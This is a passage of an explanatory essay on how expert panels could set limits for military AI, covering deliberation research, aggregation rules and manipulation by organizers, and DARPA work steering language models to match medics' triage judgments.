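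The Delft researchers measured whether their discussion changed participants' preferences. They invited 33 experts, of whom 14 took part and 12 gave usable answers. Participants came from the Dutch defense ministry, industry, research, government policy and a nongovernmental organization. Before and after an online discussion of the values at stake, they ranked five things the drone could do, plus the option of calling all five unacceptable.

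Both before and after the discussion, the group most preferred that the drone only warn the soldiers. The two options in which it asks permission to fire ranked next. Only the two options in which it fires automatically changed order. The group slightly preferred the one without facial recognition before the discussion, and preferred the one with it afterward. Most participants said they hadn't meant to change their ranking.

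With 12 people, one or two changed answers could produce a swap like this. The exercise also had no control group, and in RAND's Delphi experiments, people revised their answers when they simply answered twice. So the panels produced useful reasons but very weak evidence that discussion changes officials' values.

Deliberative polls provide better evidence, though from the general public. The political scientist James Fishkin developed this method, in which a random sample of people answer a survey, read balanced briefings, discuss the issues in small groups, question opposing experts and answer the survey again. In 2019, more than 500 American voters did this over a long weekend at an event called America in One Room. Fishkin and colleagues found that a year later the participants still differed from a control group in how they voted. They attributed the difference largely to greater political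 engagement, so it doesn't show that participants kept each opinion they had formed that weekend. This is another reason to ask a defense panel the main questions again a month later.

Discussion can also make people more extreme. In a 1961 master's thesis, James Stoner found that groups recommended riskier choices than their members had made alone. Later experiments found that groups tend to move further in whatever direction they already leaned, which psychologists call group polarization. One reason is that most of the new arguments members hear support the side the group already favors. Six operators who each mildly favor letting a drone swarm hunt down scattered tanks might strongly favor it after a discussion in which nobody mentions the refugees on the same road.

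Mixed groups and balanced briefings are meant to keep discussion from making members' views more extreme. Balanced briefings may help even when the members are alike. *Technology-Supported Moderation in Online Deliberation* (2026) cites work by Khan and Siu in which college students' political views became more moderate within homogeneous groups. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) cites research suggesting that real citizens' assemblies can make opinions more alike or more polarized, and decisions better or worse.

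Some biases seem to survive discussion unchanged. In *Hawkish Biases and Group Decision Making*, Kertzer, Holmes and colleagues (2022) ran three large experiments on biases that can push foreign policy toward conflict, including rejecting a proposal because an adversary made it, assuming an adversary's harmful act was deliberate, and gambling to avoid a loss. Groups were just as biased as individuals. Having a leader made no significant difference, and diverse groups were about as biased as homogeneous ones and slightly more likely to end in disagreement. Carly Wayne, one of the researchers, told the Harvard Gazette in *Would Russia have invaded if only Putin made the call* (2022) that the work challenges the idea of groups "as a panacea for improving decision-making".

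Organizers therefore can't rely on a good discussion to cancel out framing effects. Half the groups should get a briefing that states how many soldiers a choice could save, and the other half should get one that states how many will die.

### AI mediators

Tessler and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, built an AI system to help groups find common ground. They named it the Habermas Machine after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people will agree if they deliberate under ideal conditions.

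Each member of a group of about five privately types an opinion. One language model drafts many possible group statements, and a second predicts how each member would rank them. The system uses these predictions to choose which drafts to show the group. The members rank those drafts and privately criticize the winner, and the system then writes revised versions for them to rank.

In one experiment, people preferred the system's statements to a human mediator's 56 percent of the time. The human mediators were ordinary participants with some training and the promise of a bonus, so professionals might have done better. Agreement within groups also rose modestly. The researchers measured it as the gap between the majority's and minority's shares of a group, which grew by about eight percentage points. This is equivalent to 4 people in every 100 switching from the minority to the majority.

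Groups whose members only read each other's opinions didn't converge. But groups converged in rounds where they preferred the human mediator's statement, so the procedure may matter more than the AI. The researchers got similar results in a virtual citizens' assembly of 200 people representative of the UK population.

A defense panel would need to watch how such a system treats dissenters. In groups that disagreed, the minority averaged 29 percent of members. Minority opinions had a weight of 29 percent in the system's first statements and 36 percent in the revised ones, so the system didn't ignore them. Ordinary language models may do worse. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) reports a test in which models summarized 1,000 Americans' opinions on each of two questions. Every model represented people who thought they were in the minority less well than everyone else.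 Organizers should check any AI summary with the dissenters.

*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarizes Volpe's argument that optimizing for consensus may conflict with the purpose of deliberation, and that Habermas himself didn't think people should organize discussion around reaching consensus. Tessler and colleagues reply that people may endorse a statement because it is a fair account of their disagreement, even if it doesn't match their own view.

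The objection seems strong for red lines. If eleven officials would let a model nominate a hospital as a target when the enemy is using it as a command post, and one would never allow it, the easiest way to get all twelve to endorse a statement is to leave hospitals out. A mediator could still save time by drafting statements for a panel to criticize. But it doesn't check facts, so a panel that wrongly believes reviewers catch every mistake may get an eloquent statement based on that belief.

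### When a general speaks first

If a general opens the discussion by supporting a system, the captains in the room may agree without being persuaded. Some will assume that the general has seen intelligence they haven't. Others will worry that the general, who writes their evaluations, could mark them down for disagreeing. Once two captains have agreed, a third who objects has to contradict three people, even though the other two captains may have said nothing new.

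Psychologists call it compliance when people agree in public but still disagree in private. Organizers can detect it by comparing what people say in the group with what they write privately. Suppose that before the discussion, two of six captains privately favor letting a model nominate targets with twenty seconds of review. The general speaks in favor, and five captains then raise their hands for it. If only three favor it in their final private answers, the general seems to have persuaded one captain and won only compliance from two others. Organizers who counted only hands would have reported five captains in favor instead of three.

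The armed forces already know about this problem. The Uniform Code of Military Justice, which governs American courts-martial, requires the members of the court to vote by secret written ballot and has the most junior member count the votes. A panel that sets limits on targeting could do the same.

Anonymous discussion goes further than secret voting because it also lets people argue without revealing their rank. Devitt and colleagues report that people low in an organization's hierarchy had previously posted more ideas than their superiors on the platform used in Canberra, and won more support for them. Devitt owned the platform, so independent evidence would be welcome. Anonymity is hard to preserve in a small group, since everyone will know who wrote a comment about proportionality if the group has only one lawyer.

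Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, tried to disguise dissent by having an AI system express it. They formed 24 groups of four and randomly made three members "seniors" and one a "junior". In some discussions, the AI regularly posted counterarguments of its own. In others, the junior could also privately send it objections, which it paraphrased and posted as its own.

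The AI's own counterarguments made the atmosphere more flexible and the participants more satisfied. When the AI also relayed juniors' objections, the juniors participated more but felt less safe and less satisfied. Perhaps they disliked watching seniors dismiss their ideas as a machine's. The ranks were simulated and there were few groups, but the result is a reason to be cautious about using AI as a go-between. Having it raise standard objections, or giving that job to the facilitator, seems safer.

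The order of speaking is easier to control. If the most junior person speaks first and the general last, the captains can't repeat the general's view. They may still guess it, particularly if the general has already praised the system in public, and a captain who speaks first may say something bland. This order probably works best when each person reads out the first judgment they wrote before the session.

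Organizers can also put captains and generals in separate groups. This lets the captains speak most freely, but the generals don't hear from anyone who has worked the night shift. One solution is to separate the ranks in the morning, have facilitators present each group's arguments without names at midday, and mix the groups in the afternoon. These measures make people's answers more honest, but not necessarily less biased. Kertzer and colleagues found that groups without a leader were about as biased as groups with one.

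### Agreement on vague words

People can also agree sincerely on a sentence that they understand differently. The Defense Innovation Board's first principle says that "human beings should exercise appropriate levels of judgment" over the Pentagon's AI. People who disagree about how much judgment is appropriate can all vote for this, because it doesn't specify a level.

Officials can endorse the same principle and still disagree about how much checking it requires before a strike. Suppose twelve officials all endorse the principle, and organizers then ask each one privately how long an officer should spend checking a building that a model has nominated as a target. Six say ten minutes and six say twenty seconds. With 200 nominations a week, the first group's answer would require about 33 hours of checking and the second group's just over an hour.

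Organizers can test whether a panel really agrees on any principle it adopts. They write several cases that the principle ought to settle, have everyone answer privately, and compare the answers. If most people give the same answers, the agreement is real. If they don't, the panel can replace a vague word such as "appropriate" with something more specific or record the disagreement.

Vague wording can be useful, as US diplomats pointed out about the similar phrase in Directive 3000.09. But a developer given only the principle has to decide what it means for targeting, and so in effect sets the policy that the officials were supposed to set.

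The legal experts behind the Tallinn Manual found a good way to keep broad rules without hiding disagreement. A cyber defense research center in Estonia that NATO accredits but doesn't run invited them to explain how existing international law applies to cyber operations. The experts adopted a rule only if all of them accepted its text, as Schmitt explains in *Tallinn Manual 2.0 on the International Law Applicable to Cyber Operations*. Observers from other organizations joined the discussions but had no veto. Delegations from more than 50 states and international organizations commented on drafts, and a US State Department representative spotted a basic error, which led to an important rewrite.

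Schmitt, who directed the project, acknowledged in Just Security that the need for unanimity made the rules broad. He called a rule on states' authority over computer systems in their own territory "hardly a normative epiphany". The experts put their disagreements in a commentary below each rule, stating whether they were evenly split, whether there was a clear majority and minority, or whether only one or two of them held a view. They also included reasonable positions that none of them held and noted where the law was unsettled.

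For example, Estonia stores backups of government data in other countries. All the experts accepted the rule against violating another state's sovereignty, but the rule alone doesn't show that they disagreed about whether an attack on those backups would violate Estonia's sovereignty. Most thought it would if it disrupted the work of Estonia's government. A few thought it wouldn't, because the backups are on another state's territory.

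The experts could argue from treaties and precedents because they were describing existing law. Officials discussing values will often have neither, but a panel could still use the same format of a rule with commentary. The rule might require that an officer have enough time to check each nomination. The commentary could record that seven of the twelve members want at least ten minutes, four would accept two minutes for isolated buildings, and one would accept twenty seconds during a missile attack. Commanders could then see which cases the panel had left for them to decide.

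## Combining the answers and resisting manipulation

Seven officials may want ten minutes to check each nomination and one may accept twenty seconds, but whoever sets up the software needs a single number. An aggregation rule combines the individual answers into one group answer. Organizers should choose the rule before they see the answers, so that they can't pick whichever rule gives the result they like.

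Suppose five officials each propose a cap on how many strike nominations one officer may review per hour: 2, 4, 5, 6 and 20. The mean is 7.4, which is higher than four of the five proposed caps. The median, or middle answer, is 5, which gives the officer twelve minutes per nomination. If the last official says 200 instead of 20, the mean rises to 43.4, which leaves the officer 83 seconds per nomination, while the median stays at 5.

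The official who says 200 may not want anything close to 200, because people can gain by exaggerating when organizers use the mean. An official who wants a cap of 20 and can guess the others' answers will get exactly 20 by answering 83. The official who wants 6 can answer 0 and pull the mean down from 7.4 to 6.2. Once several people do this, their answers no longer show what any of them wants.

### Why the median is hard to game

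Neither trick works against the median. The official who wants 6 would like to raise the median from 5, but raising an answer that is already above 5 doesn't change the median, and answering below 5 would lower it. The same reasoning applies in reverse to the official who wants 4.

This works only if preferences are single-peaked, meaning each official has a favorite number and likes other numbers less the further they are from it on either side. The restriction helps because ruling out some preferences can also rule out the situations in which an official would gain by lying, as *Comparing Generalized Median Voter Schemes According to their Manipulability* explains.

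Moulin (1980), in *On strategy-proofness and single peakedness*, studied rules that ask people only for their favorite option. If preferences are single-peaked, every such rule that meets three conditions takes the median of people's answers and some fixed answers that the organizers add in advance. The conditions are that nobody can gain by lying, that the rule treats everyone alike, and that it never picks an option when another would be better for some people and worse for none. There must be fewer fixed answers than people.

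Fixed ballots are a useful way to build in caution. With two fixed ballots of 0, the list becomes 0, 0, 2, 4, 5, 6, 20 and the median falls to 4. With four fixed ballots of 0, the median falls to 2, so the most cautious official sets the result. Officials still have no reason to lie, and anyone can see how much caution the organizers added.

Some officials won't have single-peaked preferences. An official might think a cap of 20 is the worst choice because three minutes is too short for a real check but long enough for people to believe there was one. This official wants 2 but would take 200 over 20, since at 200 nobody could pretend that officers were checking. If the others answer 4, 20, 200 and 200, the official can raise the median from 20 to 200, and so get a result they prefer, by dishonestly answering 200 instead of 2.

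Answers are also harder to combine when the answer to one question depends on the answer to another. An official might allow 20 reviews an hour if the model nominates only sites it is at least 99 percent sure about, but only 4 if the threshold is 90 percent. Moulin noted that single-peakedness doesn't extend directly to choices with two dimensions. The simplest remedy is to fix the threshold first and then ask officials for the hourly cap on reviews.

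The median also hides red lines. An official who thinks the model should never nominate targets would presumably answer 0, but the median of 0, 4, 5, 6 and 20 is still 5. Organizers should therefore ask whether the use is acceptable at all before asking for a number.

The median also works poorly when a panel splits into two camps. If three officials say 2 and two say 200, the median is 2, but it becomes 200 if one of the three switches sides. Scheibe, Skutsch and Schofer (1975), in *Experiments in Delphi Methodology*, suggested ending a Delphi exercise when the spread of answers stops changing, whether or not the panel agrees, so that organizers can report a split. OBrien (1978), in *The Delphi Technique and Educational Planning*, cites researchers who found that panelists formed clusters with consistent opinions, and that these clusters were likely to be more informative to decision-makers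 than the overall result. A commander needs to know, for example, if all the operators say 200 and all the lawyers say 2.

### Red lines under different rules

For a yes-or-no question such as whether to ban a use, organizers must decide how many votes a decision requires and what happens if neither side gets them. The table shows how often a panel of 12 officials, drawn at random from a large group, would ban a use under each of five rules.

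| Rule | 20% of officials want a ban | 50% want a ban | 80% want a ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 12 must vote to ban | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | 7% |
| 9 must vote to ban | under 0.1% | 7% | 79% |
| 7 must vote to ban | 0.4% | 39% | 98% |
| 9 must vote to permit | 21% | 93% | over 99.9% |
| All 12 must vote to permit | 93% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

A panel that must be unanimous to ban a use will permit almost everything, including most uses that four-fifths of officials oppose. If any member can veto permission, the panel will ban nearly everything, including most uses that four-fifths of officials accept. Both effects grow stronger as the panel gets larger. A 24-member panel in which each member has this veto would permit a use that a fifth of officials oppose only about once in 200 tries.

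Both supermajority rules require nine votes, one to ban a use and the other to permit it, so they differ only in the default. If opinion is evenly divided, the panel bans the use 7 percent of the time when nine votes are needed to ban it and 93 percent of the time when nine are needed to permit it. The default is a value judgment about which mistake is worse, so the authority that commissions the panel, not the organizers, should set it in writing. The default could reasonably differ between uses. Nine votes seems too few to permit AI to launch nuclear weapons, whereas the panel should need a large majority to ban it from summarizing reports on enemy artillery.

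Some members might get a veto. This makes sense for military lawyers on legal questions, because a majority vote of operators can't make an unlawful strike lawful. On other questions, a veto would give lawyers' values more weight than anyone else's. Organizers can limit the veto to legal questions by requiring the lawyer to name the legal rule that the use would break. If the panel's lawyers disagree with each other, they can refer the question to the department's general counsel.

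People who speak for civilians in a war zone have a good claim to a veto on values, because the civilians bear the harm and have hardly any other influence. But soldiers under missile fire are also affected and could claim a veto over refusals. If both groups had a veto, the panel might be unable to permit or forbid a use. It is also doubtful that a refugee from one war can consent on behalf of people in another. It may work better to let either group suspend a rule only until the responsible commander answers its objection in writing.

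Votes among three or more options are easier to manipulate. Suppose five of twelve officials want to ban a use, four want to allow it with a ten-minute check, and three want to allow it without one. If the option with the most votes wins, honest voting produces a ban. The three who want no check can prevent this by voting for the ten-minute check, which then wins by seven votes to five.

No redesign of the ballot can completely fix this. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved independently in the 1970s that if at least three options can win and voters may rank them in any order, every rule that doesn't involve chance either sometimes rewards dishonest voting or makes one voter a dictator whose favorite always wins. The median is an exception only because single-peaked preferences exclude some rankings.

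When there are only two options, nobody has a reason to lie in a majority vote. Organizers could therefore break a complicated question into several yes-or-no questions, but that creates a new problem.

### Two specifications from the same nine officials

Nine officials agree that a model may nominate targets in a city only if it identifies buildings reliably and an officer has time to check each nomination. They disagree about whether those two conditions hold.

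| Officials | Is identification reliable? | Is there time to check? | Is the use acceptable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Three | Yes | No | No |
| Three | No | Yes | No |
| Result | Yes, 6–3 | Yes, 6–3 | No, 6–3 |

If the organizers put each condition to a vote and then apply the rule that everyone accepts, they get this specification:

> Identification is reliable and officers have time to check. The model should nominate targets in cities.

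If they put the use itself to a vote, they get this one:

> The model should refuse to nominate targets in cities.

Each of the nine officials is consistent, but their three majority results contradict each other under the agreed rule. A developer couldn't build a model that follows all three results and the rule.

Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma, and it isn't limited to majority voting. List and Pettit proved in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* that no procedure can always turn linked judgments into a consistent set if it must accept any consistent opinions the members hold, count all members equally, and settle every proposition in the same way, using only the votes on that proposition. The same problem occurs in courts. Grossi and Pigozzi (2012) describe a case in which the defendant is liable if the judges vote on the separate legal issues but not if they vote on the verdict.

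The dilemma doesn't arise on every panel. *A Possibility Theorem on Aggregation Over Multiple Interconnected Propositions* (List 2002) showed that majorities are consistent if the members can line up so that, on every question, everyone who says yes is on one side of everyone who says no. Such a line might be possible if the officials differed only in how cautious they were. These nine can't form one, because the three who accept the use would have to stand both in the middle and at one end.

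Voting on the conditions also gives officials a reason to lie. The three who think identification is reliable but that there is no time to check want the model to refuse. If two of them vote that identification is unreliable, that condition fails by five votes to four and the model refuses.

Whether identification is reliable and whether officers have time to check it are mostly factual questions, which a vote can't settle. The best solution here is for the panel to agree on what would count as reliable, such as an error rate below 1 percent, and on how many minutes a check needs, instead of voting on the conditions themselves. Testers can then find out whether the system meets them.

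Tests won't help if the conditions are value judgments, such as whether the expected civilian harm is acceptable and whether the risk of escalation is acceptable. Organizers should then show the panel both results and ask it to reconsider. If the contradiction remains, the authority that commissioned the panel has to choose between the specifications and should disclose that it made the choice.

### How organizers can steer a panel

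An organizer who knows how the nine officials lean can get either specification by choosing what they vote on. This doesn't require anyone to lie, and the officials may never notice.

The range of answers on a form also affects what people choose. Scheibe and colleagues cite an experiment by Ostrom and Upshaw in which people played judges. Those who considered themselves relatively harsh gave average sentences of 4 years when the scale ran from 1 to 5 years, and 21 years when it ran from 1 to 25. Officials will probably choose a lower cap from a range of 1 to 10 than from a range of 1 to 200, so a blank space for the number is safer.

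Briefings may influence answers even more. Dalkey, Brown and Cochran (1970), in *The Delphi Method, IV*, asked two groups 20 general information questions and let them revise their answers after seeing feedback. When the feedback included a relevant fact as well as the group's median and quartiles, people changed more answers and the answers became more accurate. This is a good reason to give panels facts, but it also means that whoever selects the facts can influence the answers. A briefing could mislead even if every sentence were true, for example by stating how many missile batteries a refusal would leave standing but omitting how many civilian buildings the model nominates.

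Organizers can also change the result by choosing which members to include. If they add two officials who want a cap of 20 to the original five, the mean rises from 7.4 to 11, but the median rises only from 5 to 6. If every member has a veto, organizers can block a use by adding one official who opposes it.

Dropouts can distort a panel just as much. OBrien cites one Delphi study that lost about 80 percent of its participants and two with response rates of about 30 percent. If the officials who find the exercise pointless leave after the first round, agreement on the panel may rise even though no one has changed their mind. Organizers should report the first-round answers of those who left.

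### Inventing the group's answer

In a Delphi exercise, the organizers can lie to panelists about how the group answered. OBrien cites three experiments, apparently including one by Cyphert and Gant, in which researchers gave panels false first-round results. In each, the average second-round answer moved toward the false one. OBrien concludes that organizers can use the method to guide opinion as well as collect it, but gives no figures for the size of the shifts.

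Scheibe and colleagues followed a panel for longer, having participants rate nine goals for an imaginary transportation project on a nine-point scale during class sessions. After the first round, the researchers falsified the results for one goal, which was to minimize construction and operating costs. They chose this goal because the panel had largely agreed about it, and they expected the false result to surprise most people.

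In the second round, some participants moved their ratings toward the false average. They could instead have exaggerated in the other direction to pull the average back toward what they wanted, a tactic that can work when answers are combined by taking the mean. By the third round, the ratings were close to those in the first, though slightly lower.

The lasting effect was small. The goal's average rating fell from about 6.1 in the first round to 5.9 in the fourth. Over the same rounds, four of the eight goals with honest feedback changed more, one by 0.9 points, so the drop may be ordinary drift. Still, many Delphi exercises end after two rounds, when the false result had its clearest effect. An organizer who kept falsifying the feedback could probably make the effect last.

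Expertise doesn't seem to protect people much from misleading group feedback. In *Investigating expert bias toward statistical group feedback in the Delphi Technique*, Tolon (2005) asked people with a background in mathematics to estimate the areas of irregular shapes, then gave them a deceptive group answer. Most tended to move toward it, even though they knew more than enough to make reasonable estimates themselves. Officials judging an acceptable error rate can't check their answer by measuring, so they may be easier to sway.

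Such manipulation would be hard to spot from the answers alone, because people often revise their answers for good reasons. Fish and colleagues (2020) found that in three Delphi surveys on what health researchers should measure, most participants changed at least one score between rounds.

### Leaders and suppliers

Leaders can influence a panel before it meets. Secretary of War Hegseth ordered that AI contracts include "any lawful use" language, so a serving officer who tells a panel that a model should refuse some lawful use is contradicting him. Some officers will agree with the order, some will keep quiet, and others will decline the invitation. The panel may then report strong support for the order without showing how much of it is sincere.

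Organizers can avoid a direct confrontation by asking about what the order leaves open, such as which lawful uses should require a commander's approval or what evidence of accuracy the department should demand first. This gets more honest answers to a narrower question, so presenting them as support for the order itself would be misleading.

If organizers have to ask about the order, they can have each official flip a coin in private, answer "yes, I support it" on heads, and tell the truth on tails. A superior who sees a "yes" can't tell whether the official meant it. If 70 percent say yes, organizers subtract the 50 percent who got heads. The remaining 20 percent are two-fifths of the half who told the truth, so true support is about 40 percent. The coin adds noise, and in this example organizers need about three and a half times as many officials to get the same precision as asking directly.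 Only opponents of the order ever answer "no", so those most at risk get the least protection. A second coin that sometimes requires a "no" would help them, but it would add more noise.

A leader may also want a panel mainly to build support for a decision already made. OBrien cites Pill's observation that taking part in a Delphi study often makes people strongly committed to its result. Officials who helped produce a specification may defend it sincerely even if the organizers gave them little say in its content.

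Suppliers trying to please a military customer usually want few refusals, but they have other interests too. A company might favor a confidence threshold because its own model can report confidence and a rival's can't, or a red line around something it never planned to sell. It could also suggest test conditions in which its model performs well. When its engineers brief the panel, the department's testers or a rival supplier should get to comment on the briefing. Organizers should ask everyone involved, including retired officers, who pays them.

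### Defenses and their costs

The easiest defense against manipulation is to publish a protocol before anyone answers, listing the questions, the rule for choosing members, the number of rounds and the method for combining answers. Organizers then can't switch from the median to the mean because they prefer 7.4 to 5. If the protocol is classified, they can leave a dated copy with an inspector general. A fixed protocol makes it harder to repair a bad question halfway through, so organizers should try the questions on a few officials first and record any later change. Publishing the method for combining answers also lets people work out how to game it, which is another reason to use the median.

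An independent facilitator has less reason to favor one result, but a facilitator who depends on the department for the next contract isn't very independent. An outsider may lack a security clearance or know too little about targeting to notice a slanted briefing. Two facilitators, one from inside the department and one from outside, could check each other at roughly twice the cost.

Secret answers protect officials from their superiors, though the evidence that anonymity changes what people write is weaker than one might expect. O'Brien counted 19 studies from 1936 to 1974 that compared anonymous with signed questionnaires. Thirteen found no difference, and most of the other six concluded that the differences had little practical importance. But secrecy would probably affect the answers of a captain whose general had already announced a preferred answer. Organizers should probably offer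 it, since it is easy to provide.

Parallel panels are better at detecting manipulation. The department could run one panel and an independent body another, with members drawn at random from the same list. If the panels disagree by a lot, one of the organizers may have influenced the result. The gap has to be large because, with 12 members each and opinion evenly divided, chance alone could easily produce a difference of up to 40 percentage points. Panels of 100 would reduce that to about 14 points, but few specialties could spare 200 officers. Two panels that receive the same slanted briefing may also make the same mistake.

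Minority reports let commanders see what the aggregation rule left out. An official who answered 0 can explain why no cap would be acceptable, and commanders can read that explanation whatever the median is. However, readers may recognize the writer. A facilitator can rewrite the report to disguise its author, but the author then has to check that the new version preserves the argument.

Secrecy also makes outside audits harder. Without a record connecting answers to people, an auditor can't tell whether the organizers invented some of the answers, but a superior might get hold of such a record. One compromise is to give each official a random code that only that official knows, and to show the whole panel a single list of codes and answers after every round. Officials can then check their own answers and calculate the median, while an auditor checks that the number of answers matches the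 number of attendees. To report a false median of 6 for the five original officials, the organizers would have to raise one of the three lowest answers, or add or remove at least two answers, so an official or the auditor could catch them.

Even with the codes, a general could order a captain to reveal one, and an official who finds a false answer may have to give up anonymity to prove it. If the questions are classified, only a cleared auditor can see the list, and the public has to trust the auditor. An inspector general is an obvious choice, but if the Secretary has already announced the answer to a question, an auditor from outside the department, such as one who reports to Congress, would be more convincing.

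## Fitting an AI to an expert's own decisions

Every method so far asks officials to state what they want, as a number, a vote or a sentence. Organizers could instead give officials realistic decisions to make, infer their tendencies from their choices, and set an AI to match them. This could capture judgments that people find hard to put into words. A medic may know which of two casualties to treat first without being able to write down the rule. Serving officers also wouldn't have to contradict the Secretary's policy openly, though they would still know that someone was recording their choices.

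The main test of this idea is In the Moment, a program of the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk research for the Pentagon. The program deals with battlefield triage, or deciding whom to treat first when there are more casualties than medics can handle. According to DARPA's *Developing Trustworthy AI to Inform Decisions When Every Moment Counts* (2023), two companies measure how people decide, two build AI decision-makers to decide the same way, and another, CACI, runs the evaluation. Experts on ethics and law advise them. The program focuses on decisions where trusted experts disagree and there is no right answer to train the AI on.

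### Turning choices into a profile

Researchers first guess which attributes make experts decide differently. In *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers*, Hu, Ray and colleagues (2024) used six attributes drawn from earlier research and interviews with triage experts: protocol focus, fairness, risk aversion, continuing care, moral desert and utilitarianism. Cognitive scientists then wrote 62 scenarios and labeled each option high or low on an attribute.

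In one scenario, an ambulance medic is loading a gunshot victim when he learns that the patient is an armed robber. The store clerk whom the robber shot is inside, just as badly hurt, and the ambulance has room for only one. A medic who keeps the robber is scored high on continuing care, and one who switches to the clerk is scored low. But a medic who switches may still value continuing care and think that the clerk deserves help more. Researchers can't distinguish these motives from one choice, so they need many scenarios for each person.

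Cohn, Bixler and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Human Decision Attributes to Enhance AI Trustworthiness*, estimated that an accurate profile takes 30 to 50 questions. They asked only about 12 per attribute in one study and 6 in another, and used a statistical method to smooth each person's answers into a curve. The curve shows the person's average leaning and how often they lean each way, but with so few answers, its shape depends a lot on the smoothing.

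To compare a person's curve *P* with an AI's curve *Q*, they used the Jensen-Shannon divergence. If *M* is the average of the two curves, the divergence is

½ Σ *P* log₂(*P*/*M*) + ½ Σ *Q* log₂(*Q*/*M*).

The divergence is 0 if the curves are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. For example, if a medic treats a comrade first in 8 of 10 cases and the AI does so in 5 of 10, the divergence is about 0.07.

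### Steering the model

The simplest way to steer a language model is to describe the attribute in the prompt and ask for a high or low level of it. Hu and colleagues also ran each scenario five times with a prompt asking for the target level and five times with one asking for the opposite, then counted each answer to the opposite prompt as a vote against that choice. With the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, an open model, this produced the intended choice 83 percent of the time for high targets and 86 percent for low ones, compared with about 50 percent for both without steering. The method barely worked on a smaller model, Falcon-7B.

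A prompt is a clumsy way to ask for 70 on a scale of 100. Adams, Veenhuis and colleagues, in *Large Language Model Regression for Fine-grained and Aligned Decision-Making in Medical Triage*, therefore stopped letting the model choose. Their model reads a definition of the attribute and some scored examples, then scores every option from 0 to 100. Ordinary arithmetic picks the option closest to the person's target. With several attributes, the distance between an option's scores *s* and the targets *t* is

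√((*s*₁ − *t*₁)² + (*s*₂ − *t*₂)² + … + (*sₙ* − *tₙ*)²).

They measured success with a simpler alignment score, which is in effect

1 − |average value of the AI's choices − target|,

with both values on a scale from 0 to 1. Steering raised the average score by 31 percent over an unsteered baseline.

Neither this score nor the divergence compares decisions case by case. An AI with a target of 0.5 gets a perfect alignment score if half its choices are worth 0 and half are worth 1. It could favor comrades in exactly the cases where the medic wouldn't and still appear to match the medic perfectly.

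Scoring the options lets developers store the scores and switch to another medic's profile without running the model again. But matching a detailed profile is harder than pushing one attribute up or down. In *Steerable Pluralism*, Adams, Hu and colleagues (2025) tried the method on two civilian datasets, one of moral questions from Reddit and one of chatbot answers rated on qualities such as helpfulness. The method picked the response closest to the target 55 to 68 percent of the time, compared with about 50 percent for guessing. The largest model did best, so current models would probably do better.

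Molineaux, Weber and colleagues built an alternative to this kind of steering. Their system, described in *Aligning to Human Decision-Makers in Military Medical Triage*, finds similar past decisions and adapts them to the new patient.

### Whether medics trusted their own copies

The largest reported test comes from McVay, de Visser and colleagues, in *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*. They recruited 75 people, mostly combat medics, from the Virginia Air National Guard and the Army's 25th Infantry Division, and analyzed 64 of them. They measured four attributes:

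- **Merit focus:** how far someone ranks patients by their moral responsibility for the situation.
- **Affiliation focus:** how far someone ranks patients by their closeness to the medic's own unit.
- **Personal safety:** how far someone puts their own safety first when there is danger.
- **Search or stay:** how far someone prefers looking for more casualties to treating the current ones.

The researchers then showed each participant the decisions of an AI set to a profile similar to their own, an AI set to a very different one, and an unsteered baseline. Participants trusted an AI more when its decisions were closer to their own, with a correlation of 0.22 when the AI matched a single attribute and 0.23 when it matched several. This similarity accounted for only about 5 percent of the variation in trust (the square of the correlation).

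The results for delegation look much stronger. When participants had to delegate decisions to either the aligned AI or the baseline, they chose the aligned AI 85 percent of the time. Each one-unit rise in alignment multiplied the odds of preferring the aligned AI by 2.75, but McVay and colleagues don't specify how big a unit is.

These results are compatible, because a forced choice records even a slight preference as a clear win. It also leaves out the option of delegating to neither. The 85 percent therefore doesn't mean that medics would delegate 85 percent of their decisions. That level of delegation is DARPA's goal for the program's second phase, up from 60 percent in the first, according to *Building AI That Humans Can Trust* (2026) by Kitware, one of the companies building the AI.

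It is also unclear how much the personal profiles mattered. McVay and colleagues report that the difference between the aligned and baseline AIs was larger than the variation in participants' attribute scores. If medics resemble each other that closely, an AI set to the average medic's profile might have beaten the baseline nearly as often. Organizers should test each person's own profile against the average one. If the average does about as well, a single specification could serve everyone.

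Earlier tests were less encouraging. In a study of 32 medics, doctors, nurses and paramedics, Cohn and colleagues found no significant link between alignment and trust. They then redesigned the scenarios, added injury severity scores and found a link for one attribute, the priority people give to saving the most lives. A link for a second attribute, the weight people give to patients' quality of life afterward, appeared only when they rescored the same data with a new method. Rescoring after a disappointing result makes it easier to find a link by chance, so McVay's study is better evidence.

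McVay and colleagues also tested the profiles in a virtual-reality emergency, where people had more freedom to act than in a questionnaire. The profiles predicted whom people treated first and whom they evacuated, among other things. This suggests that the questions measure something real, but the researchers don't report how accurate the predictions were.

In October 2025, the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory used the program's methods in trials with DARPA at two British bases, Defence Online (2026) reported. The trials covered priorities such as favoring comrades or helping attackers, according to The Defense Post's *UK, US Test When Medics Trust AI With Life-or-Death Decisions*. No detailed results seem to have been published.

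### Cyber defense

DARPA originally planned to spend the second phase on mass-casualty triage, but the work has moved to cybersecurity. The attributes there are confidentiality (keeping data secret), integrity (keeping it unaltered) and availability (keeping services running). They often conflict. For example, rebuilding a hacked server removes the intruder but takes the server offline.

Mujtaba, Ravichandran and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment of Autonomous Cyber Defense Agents via Adaptive Policy Shaping*, trained an AI to defend a simulated network without rewarding it for protecting three critical servers. They then mixed its usual behavior with a second policy that favors whichever attribute the operator chooses. The probability of each action is

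(1 − α) × (usual probability) + α × (probability under the operator's priority).

The table shows results for confidentiality on a network of 16 machines. The reward measures how well the AI defends the rest of the network, and zero is the best possible score.

| Defender | Steps that follow the priority | Damage to critical servers | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes no defensive action | 0% | 0.61 | −3,199 |
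| Unsteered (α = 0) | 0% | 0.61 | −588 |
| Half steered (α = 0.5) | 53% | 0.29 | −991 |
| Fully steered (α = 1) | 100% | 0.27 | −3,648 |

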